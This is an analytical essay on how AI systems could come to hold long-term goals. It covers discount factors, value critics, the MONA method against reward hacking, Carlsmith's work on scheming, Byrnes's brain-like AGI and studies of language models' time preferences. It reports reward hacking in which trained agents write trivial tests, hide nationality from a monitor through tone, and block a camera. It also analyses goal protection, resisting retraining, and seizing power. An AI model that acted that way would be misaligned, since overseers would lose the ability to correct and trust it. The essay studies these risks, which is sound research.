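The textbook value function is a critic that evaluates individual moments. If it discounts reward by a factor of e per day, a plan that pays off in twenty years, or 7,305 days, has its reward weighted by e^(−7,305), so the AI chooses a single unit of reward available now instead.

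In this design, only the discount factor determines how much a known delay matters. With a time constant of τ days, the AI chooses the plan if

50 × e^(−7,305/τ) > 1

This requires a time constant of more than 1,867 days, or 5.1 years. If the AI updates its estimates every 0.3 seconds, γ has to be within 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. The plan due in 200 years would require a time constant of 51 years.

An engineer could also change the shape of the discount curve. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes a reinforcement learning agent that discounts roughly hyperbolically but still uses familiar TD methods. An AI that discounts this way can still be impatient. With a discount rate k of 1 per day, the plan is worth 50/7,306, or about 0.007, so the AI still takes the unit. It chooses the plan only if k is below 2.45 per year. At 0.15 per year, the rate implied by people's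 typical answers about money ten years away, the plan is worth 12.5.

A long time constant is not enough if the AI never learns about distant rewards. If every training episode lasts an hour, the critic gets no feedback from later events, so it can't learn from experience what year 20 is worth, even with γ at 1. Engineers also have a reason to shorten the horizon, because a critic that counts years of reward learns slowly about any single event.

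### A critic over concepts

A critic over concepts gives value to the ideas that make up a plan. Suppose that the outcome is worth 100 when the AI represents it as fully real, but that a plan this distant seems only 5% real. Its value is then

100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5

and the AI chooses it. Moving the date to 200 years from now matters only if it changes how real the plan seems or how likely it is to succeed. If these fall to 0.02 and 0.4, the plan is worth 0.8 and the AI takes the unit. But a program that expects its copies to be running in 200 years may have little reason to lower either number.

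The discount factor still affects how long the plan keeps its value, because under the TD rule an unrewarded thought gradually loses value when γ is below 1. With a time constant of one day and a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls from 2.5 to 1 after about nine days of continuous thought, and to 37% of its starting level after ten. An AI that worked on the plan around the clock would therefore prefer the unit after about nine days, while someone who thought about it for ten minutes a day would take 3.6 years to reach that point.

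Engineers could prevent this by stopping learning after training, providing rewards along the way, or using Byrnes's rule, in which γ is 1 and an unchanging thought keeps its value. The horizon could still shrink if failures made distant plans seem less real, or if the AI learned to dislike long waits, since delay would then be one of the concepts it assigns value to.

The AI might also try to protect its goal, since any agent that wants something has a reason to go on wanting it. If it understood that further learning would weaken the goal, it would have a reason to avoid that learning.

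In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it, which nobody yet knows how to do. He still expects such an AI to have preferences about the future and to make decisions mainly to satisfy them. A critic over concepts would produce such an AI, but this prediction fits awkwardly with his claim that an 18-year-old's plan to become a doctor almost always depends on immediate approval. If valuing an outcome is enough to make an AI work towards it for years, it could be enough for some people too. Byrnes partly accepts this, since he thinks sociopaths and unusually "agentic" people can be a bit more like the AI he describes.

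### A reward for the thought of the plan

An engineer could instead reward the AI each day for having the plan in mind. Suppose that this brings 2 units a day and that the work costs 1. Counting in whole days from today, the plan is worth

(2 − 1) × (1 + e^(−1) + e^(−2) + …) = 1.58

The AI chooses the plan even though its time constant is still one day. The outcome adds almost nothing, so its date doesn't matter. But the margin is narrow. If the reward and the cost are spread evenly over each day, the total is exactly 1 and the AI has no preference.

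The discount factor determines how well the AI persists through setbacks. Suppose that today's work subtracts 3 units of value and each later day's work subtracts 1. Today brings a net loss of 1 and the later days together are worth only 0.58, so the plan's value is −0.42. The AI would abandon a 20-year plan because of one bad day. With a time constant of 30 days, the same plan would be worth 28.5, and the bad day would hardly affect its value.

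The AI would also stop if the reward for the thought faded or if another activity offered more reward. If it could get the 2 units by picturing the plan without doing the work, picturing it would be worth 3.16, twice as much as working. An engineer therefore has to make the reward depend on real progress, which is difficult when the result won't be known for 20 years. One solution is to have someone else judge each step.

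### MONA and the far-sighted overseer

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built systems along these lines. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r_now + r_approval

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so γ is effectively zero. If an overseer gave the first step of the 20-year plan an approval of 2.5, this agent would choose it over 1 unit now.

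Like a reward for the thought of a plan, MONA rewards the agent now for something that may turn out well much later. But MONA's reward depends on the overseer's judgement of an action, and the agent doesn't have to imagine the outcome or find it appealing.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff and a human might not notice the connection. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

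| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that bad code passed | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | The agent pushed in one box |

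The first two tasks used a version of Google's language model Gemini. In the programming task, the model earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering all the important cases. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the program trivial to write. Its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way avoided the penalty by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then basing its decision on that tone. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's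 did not.

In MONA, the far-sightedness comes from the overseer, because the agent has no incentive to control anything after its current step. The agent learns to act for the long term only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, that top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it.

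The MONA paper also proves that an agent with no foresight can act optimally if the approval is good enough. If r_approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the action with the highest total of immediate reward and approval is also the best long-term action. If it equals the value under a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume that training finds the best action. They imply that a MONA agent's behaviour can have any time horizon, if the overseer can judge actions that far ahead.

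Approval doesn't have to be perfect. In the box task, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's estimates. When the errors were large, the agent had to optimise more than one step ahead to complete the task, but some horizons long enough for that were still short enough to avoid hacking.

It matters more that the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model complete each decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. If an overseer waited 20 years and then rewarded each step for the real outcome, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent would again have an incentive to manipulate that outcome.

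A practical system would probably need a computer model to do much of the oversight. Heath (2026) tried this in the box task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted hacking, and the difference between their predictions was the reward. The table compares the best result with figures from the original project's published data.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
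|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval usually failed to do anything useful, so its clean record is only weak evidence of safety. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and further training could have produced either more useful behaviour or more hacking.

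Even with a good overseer, MONA does not prevent one-step hacks, such as persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. It also does not guarantee that the agent has no long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models can write coherent paragraphs even though they learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). They add that a model with a "character" might pursue aims that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

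### Goals that reach beyond the training episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how an AI could come to care about outcomes too late to affect its training. His report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AIs might pretend to share their developers' aims during training to gain power later. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, nothing in August can affect it, so no episode can be longer than six months.

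The limit matters for safety. Suppose no AI will be able to seize power for at least six months. A model that cares only about reward within a shorter episode has no reason to help prepare for a takeover, and might report other AIs that do. A model with longer-term goals might start preparing immediately.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible in that time, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals earn the same reward if they lead to the same behaviour during training. Training might then produce the longer-term goal because it is simpler. It might also produce that goal even if it earns slightly less reward, because the training is too weak to remove it.

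A critic that assigns value to concepts would make an AI more likely to care about outcomes beyond the time limit used in training. If an AI is trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes, each coin it collects adds value to the concept "gold coin", which doesn't include the time limit. Unless the limit becomes part of what the critic values, a coin next year could be as attractive as a coin now.

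Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now. Yet some people try to influence events on that scale, so a process without foresight can produce minds with very long-term goals. But people also learn from language and culture, so the human example tells us little about how often AI training would do the same.

Developers may also encourage long-term goals deliberately. If an overseer rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase a company's long-term profits, the model may learn to seek the overseer's reward. But with a very good overseer, the model that gets the most reward might be one that actually aims at long-term profits. MONA removes the incentive to plan for later rewards, but even there, approval for far-sighted actions could teach an agent to value distant outcomes.

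There are also reasons to expect goals to stay within the episode. A model that cares only about the next ten minutes can earn just as much reward as one with a longer-term goal, so training doesn't directly push it to care about anything later. A longer-term goal can also reduce reward. Suppose that in the last minute the model can spend a coin on a machine that will make ten coins tomorrow. A model that wants coins over all time buys the machine and finishes the episode with one coin fewer, so training pushes it away from that goal. Developers can include many such choices on purpose. Carlsmith uses the term "mundane adversarial training" for the general method of putting a model in situations where the intended goal and a mistaken one lead to different actions.

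These tests become less reliable once a model understands that it is in training. It might decline to buy the machine because doing so would lead developers to change its goal. A long-term goal could also give the model a reason to earn high reward now and keep its goal for later. Training might then strengthen the goal because it helps the model do well. Carlsmith therefore sees value in shaping a model's goals before it understands its situation, although he doubts that developers can count on preventing that understanding.

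Developers can also be wrong about how long an episode is. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. The developers treated each day as a separate episode, so the agent should have taken the unit. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method did. But with some settings, Q-learning produced agents that gave the reward away almost 90% of the time, even though the method was supposed to ignore later episodes. These agents were very simple, but they show that training can favor actions that pay off after what developers call the end of an episode.

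The arguments show that short episodes alone can't rule out long-term goals, particularly if the AI values a concept that isn't tied to a particular time. They don't establish how likely those goals are.

### What language models choose when asked

Researchers have measured language models' time preferences with the kind of questions psychologists ask people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the future amount that a model valued equally with $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit was also better for more capable models, although the main analysis excluded models that gave inconsistent answers.

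Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The shape of the discount curve alone doesn't support this, because a hyperbola can be steep or shallow.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured how steep the curve is, using a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between sums of money. The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, so the models discounted three to eight times less steeply. Rates on this questionnaire are normally per day. If they held for 20 years, a model with a k of 0.005 would value the plan with a 50% chance of 100 units at 1.33 and choose it, while a person with a k of 0.013 would value it at 0.52 and take the unit. But this is a long extrapolation, because the questionnaire covers delays of only about six months.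 People's answers about money ten years away also imply a much lower rate.

The preferences were also unstable. Reasoning in writing before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) more impatient, but made one with 8 billion more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, failed a more basic test of consistency, which is being more willing to wait when the later sum is larger or comes sooner.

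Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether a model takes deadlines into account. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger sum about half the time. Its answers depended mostly on the order of the options, and hardly at all on whether the larger sum was $100,000 or $500,000. Of the 29 other models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and models in the Claude family, made the right choice at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models reached that rate with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

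The researchers could detect the deadline in Qwen3-4B's internal activity, where short and long periods formed an ordered pattern. Adding a fixed signal to that activity made the model favour long-term answers, multiplying the odds by about 3.4, but a stronger signal made its writing worse. So a model can represent how far away something is without using that information sensibly, and engineers can change its apparent patience without changing any discount factor.

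A model's stated preference may not be its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller amounts now. When the researchers asked how it had decided, it answered that it had no preferences or use for money and had estimated what an impatient person would choose. This explanation may not describe how the model actually chose, but it is plausible because language models learn from text in which people discuss such choices. A hyperbolic discount curve in a model's answers could therefore be an imitation of human impatience.

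A model's stated preferences also may not guide what it does. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether each answer matched the option the model had ranked highest. The largest models' answers matched more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance if there are many options but leaves many mismatches. The test also covered only what models said, not what they did. A better test of time preference would be to give a model a limited budget for a real task and let it spend some on something whose benefits come only after the task is over.

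### Long tasks and distant outcomes

Researchers often describe an AI's abilities by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This is different from how far ahead the AI's goals reach, though the two are easy to confuse. A MONA agent can complete a long task while optimising only one step at a time, because the overseer's approval guides it through the whole sequence. An AI that can work for only ten minutes could use that time to plant an oak for the timber it would provide in a century.

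An AI can also work much faster than a person. If it finishes a month of human work in an hour, a reward at the end keeps 96% of its value even with a discounting time constant of one day. Success at longer tasks is therefore poor evidence that an AI gives weight to more distant outcomes. Discounting by a discount factor depends on how much time passes for the AI, while discounting by a critic that evaluates concepts depends on how real the outcome seems.

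Longer tasks may still lead to longer-term goals. Developers who want an AI to do months of work may train it on much longer episodes. Carlsmith notes that this weakens any reassurance that the AI's goals end with the episode. Completing long projects would also give a critic over concepts evidence that distant plans can work. If this experience raised the apparent reality of the 20-year plan from 5% to 10%, the plan's value would double from 2.5 to 5 with no change in the discount factor.

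## Whether such an AI cares about the outcome or about the thought of it

An AI that chooses a 20-year plan to eradicate malaria over an immediate reward could have different motives. It might want malaria to disappear, or it might want the reward it gets from thinking about the plan. It might also want to be the kind of agent that fights malaria, as a medical student may want to be someone who studies every evening. All three motives could produce the same work for years. To tell them apart, someone would have to offer the AI one of the three things it might want without the other two.

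### Three offers

Suppose engineers make the AI three separate offers. They could give it the false belief that malaria is gone. They could hand the project to a more capable AI and erase the first AI's memory of it. Or they could alter the AI so that it enjoys thinking about the plan without doing any of the work.

| What the AI wants | False belief in success | Handing over and forgetting | Enjoying the thought without the work |
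|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria to disappear | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| The rewarding thought | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| To be an agent that fights malaria | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

These predictions are approximate. An AI that wants malaria to disappear would also refuse to hand over the project if it doubted the other AI was better. An AI that takes pride in fighting malaria might agree to hand it over if it thought a good malaria fighter would step aside.

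In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes a man partway through a long disarmament project that he hopes will prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. Byrnes is sure the man would refuse, because losing his motivation would harm the project. The refusal suggests that he isn't working just for pleasant feelings, but he might be protecting either the project or his idea of himself.

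The AI has to judge each offer in advance, using the values it has now. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he knows it would produce very intense feelings, the thought of taking it hardly attracts him, because his learned values respond much more to experience than to what he reads. Similarly, an AI could get all its reward from a thought and still refuse an offer to enjoy that thought without working for the outcome, if it had never learned to value the reward itself.

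### Present thoughts about distant things

In Byrnes's account, a person acts on a plan because the present thought of it has positive valence. Such thoughts are about things in the world, and a reward that depends on those thoughts can make an agent choose as if the things mattered to it. So the account doesn't imply that people and brain-like AIs can care only about their own thoughts.

Byrnes illustrates this with an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers to permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes presses a button that puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for humans ever to observe. Byrnes would press it. The offers get worse, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know.

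He says he refuses because the thought of the aliens' suffering causes him immediate displeasure, as real as stubbing his toe. He would probably still refuse if Omega also promised to erase his memory of the choice, because he has to think about the dead aliens while deciding. If so, his displeasure doesn't make the choice selfish in the usual sense, since he would turn down an offer that removed the displeasure but left the aliens dead. An AI could also care about an outcome in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

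### What each design would do

An AI whose critic over moments had a time constant of one day would never have chosen the malaria plan, so it would accept any of the three offers for an extra unit of reward today. If the horizon were decades, the AI would value the reward it expected when malaria disappeared. If that reward depended on a database showing no cases, a falsified database would satisfy the AI, but a false belief that left the database unchanged would have no value to it.

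In the earlier example, a critic over concepts valued the 20-year plan, which had a 50% chance of success, at 2.5. If another AI had a 60% chance of success, handing over the project would be worth 3, so an AI with this critic would hand it over. It would refuse the false belief and the effortless enjoyment if either would end the work and reduce the chance of success to almost nothing.

That assumes the valued concept is "malaria gone". When Byrnes explains his desire for cake, the concept that gains value is "myself eating prinsesstårta", which someone else eating a slice would not satisfy. If engineers reward an AI only for its own successes, it may come to value "myself eradicating malaria" and refuse to hand over the project. The critic also has to distinguish between malaria being gone and the AI merely believing that it is. Both thoughts contain the concept "malaria gone", so a crude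 weighted sum could favour the false belief, just as it could favour daydreaming about cake over looking for a cash machine.

An AI rewarded for having the plan in mind valued working at 1.58 and picturing the plan without working at 3.16. If it has learned to expect that reward, it would accept the alteration. It would refuse to hand over the project and forget it, because the reward would stop. It might also refuse to believe that malaria was gone, even after doctors had cured the last patient, because it would get less reward with no plan left to think about. If the engineers rewarded it for picturing success instead, it would be drawn to the false belief that malaria was gone.

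A MONA agent would choose whichever offer its overseer approved of most, so its choice would mainly show what the overseer thinks.

These designs probably won't make an AI want to be a certain kind of agent unless its rewards or valued concepts involve its view of itself. According to Byrnes, Approval Reward does this in people. He notes that some people care how they would look to a cartoon character. The character doesn't exist, so they can't manipulate it and have to act in a way it would admire.

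### Goals without approval

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to lack Approval Reward by default but still have preferences about the future and act on them. Even if programmers learned how to include Approval Reward, it might work differently in an AI, which wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Developers might also leave it out for competitive reasons.

Byrnes doesn't make the same prediction about language models. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he says that they imitate people and so behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Researchers disagree about whether that behaviour would last as the models became more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI.

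His prediction matters because an AI without Approval Reward would tend to protect its goals, since losing a desire makes success less likely. Suppose engineers plan to remove the AI's desire to eradicate malaria, and the AI expects this to reduce the chance of success from 50% to 5%. By its present values, its plan to eradicate malaria would drop in value from 2.5 to 0.25. It would therefore resist the change unless it got something else worth more than 2.25 in return. It might be content afterwards, but that wouldn't make it more willing to accept the change now.

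According to Byrnes, people mostly judge their own desires by what their friends and idols would admire. If a student's friends admire people who change their minds, she can be proud of changing hers. Approval therefore doesn't particularly encourage people to keep a goal.

The same difference affects what happens when an agent reflects on its desires. A person who loves sweets but wishes she didn't may find a way to stop eating them. Byrnes expects an AI without Approval Reward to have few such conflicts, so reflection would mainly help it pursue its existing goals more effectively.

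In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls goal protection a very strong default, but not inevitable, because an AI could have other desires that make it accept changes to its goals. Some young radicals tell their friends to shoot them if they become conservative in old age, yet many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades. Byrnes admits that these people may be making the best of something they couldn't prevent. An AI that can edit its own code might be able to prevent such changes.

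### What would drive the machine's long plans

Byrnes also claims that approval is almost always what gets people to start long plans. A critic can reasonably ask why an AI that isn't motivated by approval would pursue such plans relentlessly rather than give up on them.

Part of Byrnes's answer is that an AI with no desires about the future would be too ineffective to count as AGI. If he is right, developers who succeed in building AGI will have given it such desires, deliberately or not. But this argument doesn't explain how the desires would work.

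A better answer combines valued concepts with strong foresight. Byrnes describes a brain-like AGI as having two learning processes, one that learns about the world and finds plans that suit the AI's current desires, and another that changes those desires in response to reward. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's knowledge but not her desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives her a new desire. Once the AI values "malaria gone", the first process can search for ways to achieve it, and each step can be attractive as part of a good plan even if the step itself brings no reward.

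People might still need approval because their plans compete with hunger, tiredness and boredom. If becoming a doctor is worth 0.6 to a student and an evening of anatomy subtracts 0.7, she needs more than 0.1 from approval or something else to keep studying. An AI that experienced no tedium wouldn't need that help, though engineers might give an AI something like boredom to stop it from repeating useless actions. This is a plausible way to reconcile Byrnes's two claims, but he doesn't make the argument himself.

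There is little evidence that people pursue long plans without being motivated by approval. Byrnes compares the AI to unusually "agentic" people, but he also says that a key way to make someone more agentic is to show them that others will approve. These people may depend on approval as much as anyone. Sociopaths would be better examples, but Byrnes's main example is his impression of a former boss.

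The AI's goal might also fade if γ is below 1 and no reward arrives, and even good foresight won't motivate the AI if it no longer values what it foresees. Byrnes leaves open how much an AGI would rely on planning and how much on learned habits, which need continued changes to its desires. If it relies mostly on planning, a few strongly valued concepts could guide it for decades, but if it relies mostly on habits, it may need frequent rewards along the way, as people seem to.

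### When long-term goals compete with pride

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, posted in July 2026, Byrnes considers giving an AGI some human social drives. One is Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that someone else is feeling good. He thinks this drive alone would create a dangerous long-term goal, because a powerful AI might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Approval Reward could counteract this by making the AI proud of being honest, helpful and respectful of people's wishes.

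He worries that the long-term goal would eventually override the AI's other motives. Suppose an AI wants as much bliss as possible but also takes pride in following society's norms. It could gradually change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. If a sudden change would add 2 units of value but subtract 5 through lost pride, the AI would refuse. But if it split the change into 200 steps, each adding 0.01 and subtracting only 0.005 because the step seems harmless, it would take every step.

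Byrnes presents the arguments for and against this worry as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist replies that an AI with foresight would notice the pattern and object to it. In the example, it would judge the 200 steps as one plan and refuse because of the loss of 5. This resembles Ainslie's personal rules, in which a person resists a small temptation by treating it as one of a series. People often fail to do this. For the optimist to be right, the AI would also have to take pride in the eventual effect of its actions as well as in each action.

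The optimist also argues that there must be a suitable strength for Sympathy Reward, at which it should matter without overwhelming everything else, because an extremely strong one would make the AI pursue bliss ruthlessly and an extremely weak one would have no effect. Byrnes accepts that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting. The range of suitable strengths might be very narrow, or it might shift as the AI became more capable.

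Another concern is that pride may depend on the possibility of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A sufficiently powerful AI could tell lies that nobody would ever discover. But on reflection, he thinks his honesty has more to do with his self-image, because he doesn't mind annoying people when he is confident he is right. He concludes that pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set it up correctly.

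He doubts that wanting approval from particular people would make an AI honest, because it could more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest. He would still include some of this motive, since the AI has to share its ideas with real people, and wanting their approval has both good and bad effects. He is more hopeful about also giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion, which might grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks something like this happened to him.

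Byrnes wants an AGI to have long-term goals, but not only those. He currently favours a plan in which an AGI studies how the world could handle the arrival of superintelligence and tells people their options. The AGI would do this badly if it cared too little about the future, and would escape and take charge itself if it cared too much. Byrnes tentatively thinks there is a workable level of concern between the two, since some people seem to have it. He still expects the plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives seem worse.

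### Carlsmith's case for avoiding long-term aims

Joe Carlsmith would mostly avoid giving AIs long-term aims of their own. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI would need long-term aims only as far as its instructions required them. Its safety would depend mainly on its refusal to take "rogue" actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

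Carlsmith is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AIs will end up with strange, inhuman motives that lead to catastrophe. He agrees that if a powerful AI pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as it could, the result could be almost worthless to people. But he thinks a refusal to seize power leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes some mistakes no person would make. Similarly, an AI's reasons for refusing could be strange as long as it refused whenever it had a dangerous opportunity.

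Carlsmith considers four features of an AI's motives: how satisfied it is with its best safe option (S), how averse it is to rogue actions themselves (I), how much it fears failure (F) and how much it wants the power it could gain (A). In a simplified version, if an attempt to seize power would succeed with probability p, the AI makes the attempt when

pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

Suppose p is 0.9, F is 5 and S is 2. If A is 10, the aversion I has to be at least 6.5 to stop the AI. If A is 3, an aversion of 0.2 is enough. Weak long-term aims would reduce A, because power would be less useful to the AI. As p approaches 1, the fear of failure no longer matters, which is why Byrnes warns that an AI that only fears getting caught would wait for a really good plan.

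Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term aims might find a harmful strategy that its other motives don't rule out. This is the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, and Byrnes's example of gradually changing norms is similar. Carlsmith also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than people. But he thinks people may have to take that risk for a while, with earlier systems that can help make later ones safe.

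The two men disagree partly because they imagine different situations. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, built with methods like today's. Byrnes assumes that someone has already built a brain-like AGI, that it could soon become far more powerful, and that other groups are at most a year or two behind. He doubts that an AI that only helps people with what they were already doing would prevent one of those groups from causing a disaster. He also expects that an AI would flatter people if it wanted their immediate approval, and brainwash them if it wanted their eventual approval.

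The MONA experiments give Carlsmith's approach some support, because agents with no incentive to plan for later rewards still did useful work over several steps. But the tasks were short, and the agents needed an overseer who could recognise a good step. If nobody can judge the early steps of a 20-year project, Byrnes's claim that an AI needs its own concern for the future becomes more persuasive.

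### Trying to limit the AI's horizon

Choosing a small discount factor should keep an AI's concerns short-term if it has a critic over moments. With a critic over concepts, the discount factor affects how value is learned and how long it lasts, but not necessarily which outcomes the AI cares about. If "malaria gone" is already worth 2.5, changing the time constant from one day to one hour leaves it at 2.5 at first. With a learning rate of 0.1, thinking about it continuously without reward would then reduce its value to 1 in about nine hours instead of nine days. The AI would still have some time to act before its goal faded, and the change could also erode values that developers want to keep, such as honesty.

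Even an AI that only wants a rewarding thought may care about the distant future. Byrnes points out that an AI planning to stimulate its own reward would realise that people might stop it. It would then have a reason to seize control of its surroundings first. If it valued the concept of uninterrupted reward, it might want to protect that reward for centuries, even if its discount factor gave little weight to tomorrow.

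Changing the reward function is another possible remedy. Byrnes thinks that if a brain-like AGI has several drives, such as curiosity and altruism, changing how much each one counts could change its plans and deepest desires immediately. But an AI with long-term goals would want to control that setting itself. New rewards can also change its desires gradually, through learning, and the AI could try to prevent that. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals. It could also alter its own learning rate, or build a successor with the same goals and different learning code. Resisting such changes would be useful if the AI's goals were good, but it would stop developers from correcting bad ones. An AI that only wanted a rewarding thought might welcome a change that made the thought more rewarding, whereas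 one that wanted malaria to disappear would resist the change if it made success less likely.

Developers also have to decide whether to let the AI's values keep changing. Byrnes expects continued updates to bring its desires closer to whatever the reward function rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake. If the reward includes positive human feedback, the AI could learn to force people to give that feedback. An AI that began by wanting malaria to disappear could end up wanting only the official signal of success. Updates could also shorten the AI's time horizon if years of work brought no reward, or lengthen it if several long projects succeeded.

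Stopping the updates would preserve a bad goal as well as a good one. Even a good goal could change in meaning, because the AI would keep learning about the world. Suppose developers give it a lasting desire for "human flourishing". A new technology might fit some of the ideas in that concept and conflict with others. A person would consult her feelings about the new case, but an AI without similar social instincts might extend the concept in a way its developers would find appalling.

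Byrnes thinks it may help to update an AI's sense of what is good only in situations where its developers trust the reward. He suggests that human brains do something similar, learning to recognise other people mainly when others are physically present and no longer updating that ability when a person is alone. This could explain why most people don't gradually learn to exploit absent friends, even when they could get away with it. The developers would still have to identify those situations in advance, including ones created by technology that doesn't exist yet, and Byrnes has no complete plan for doing so.
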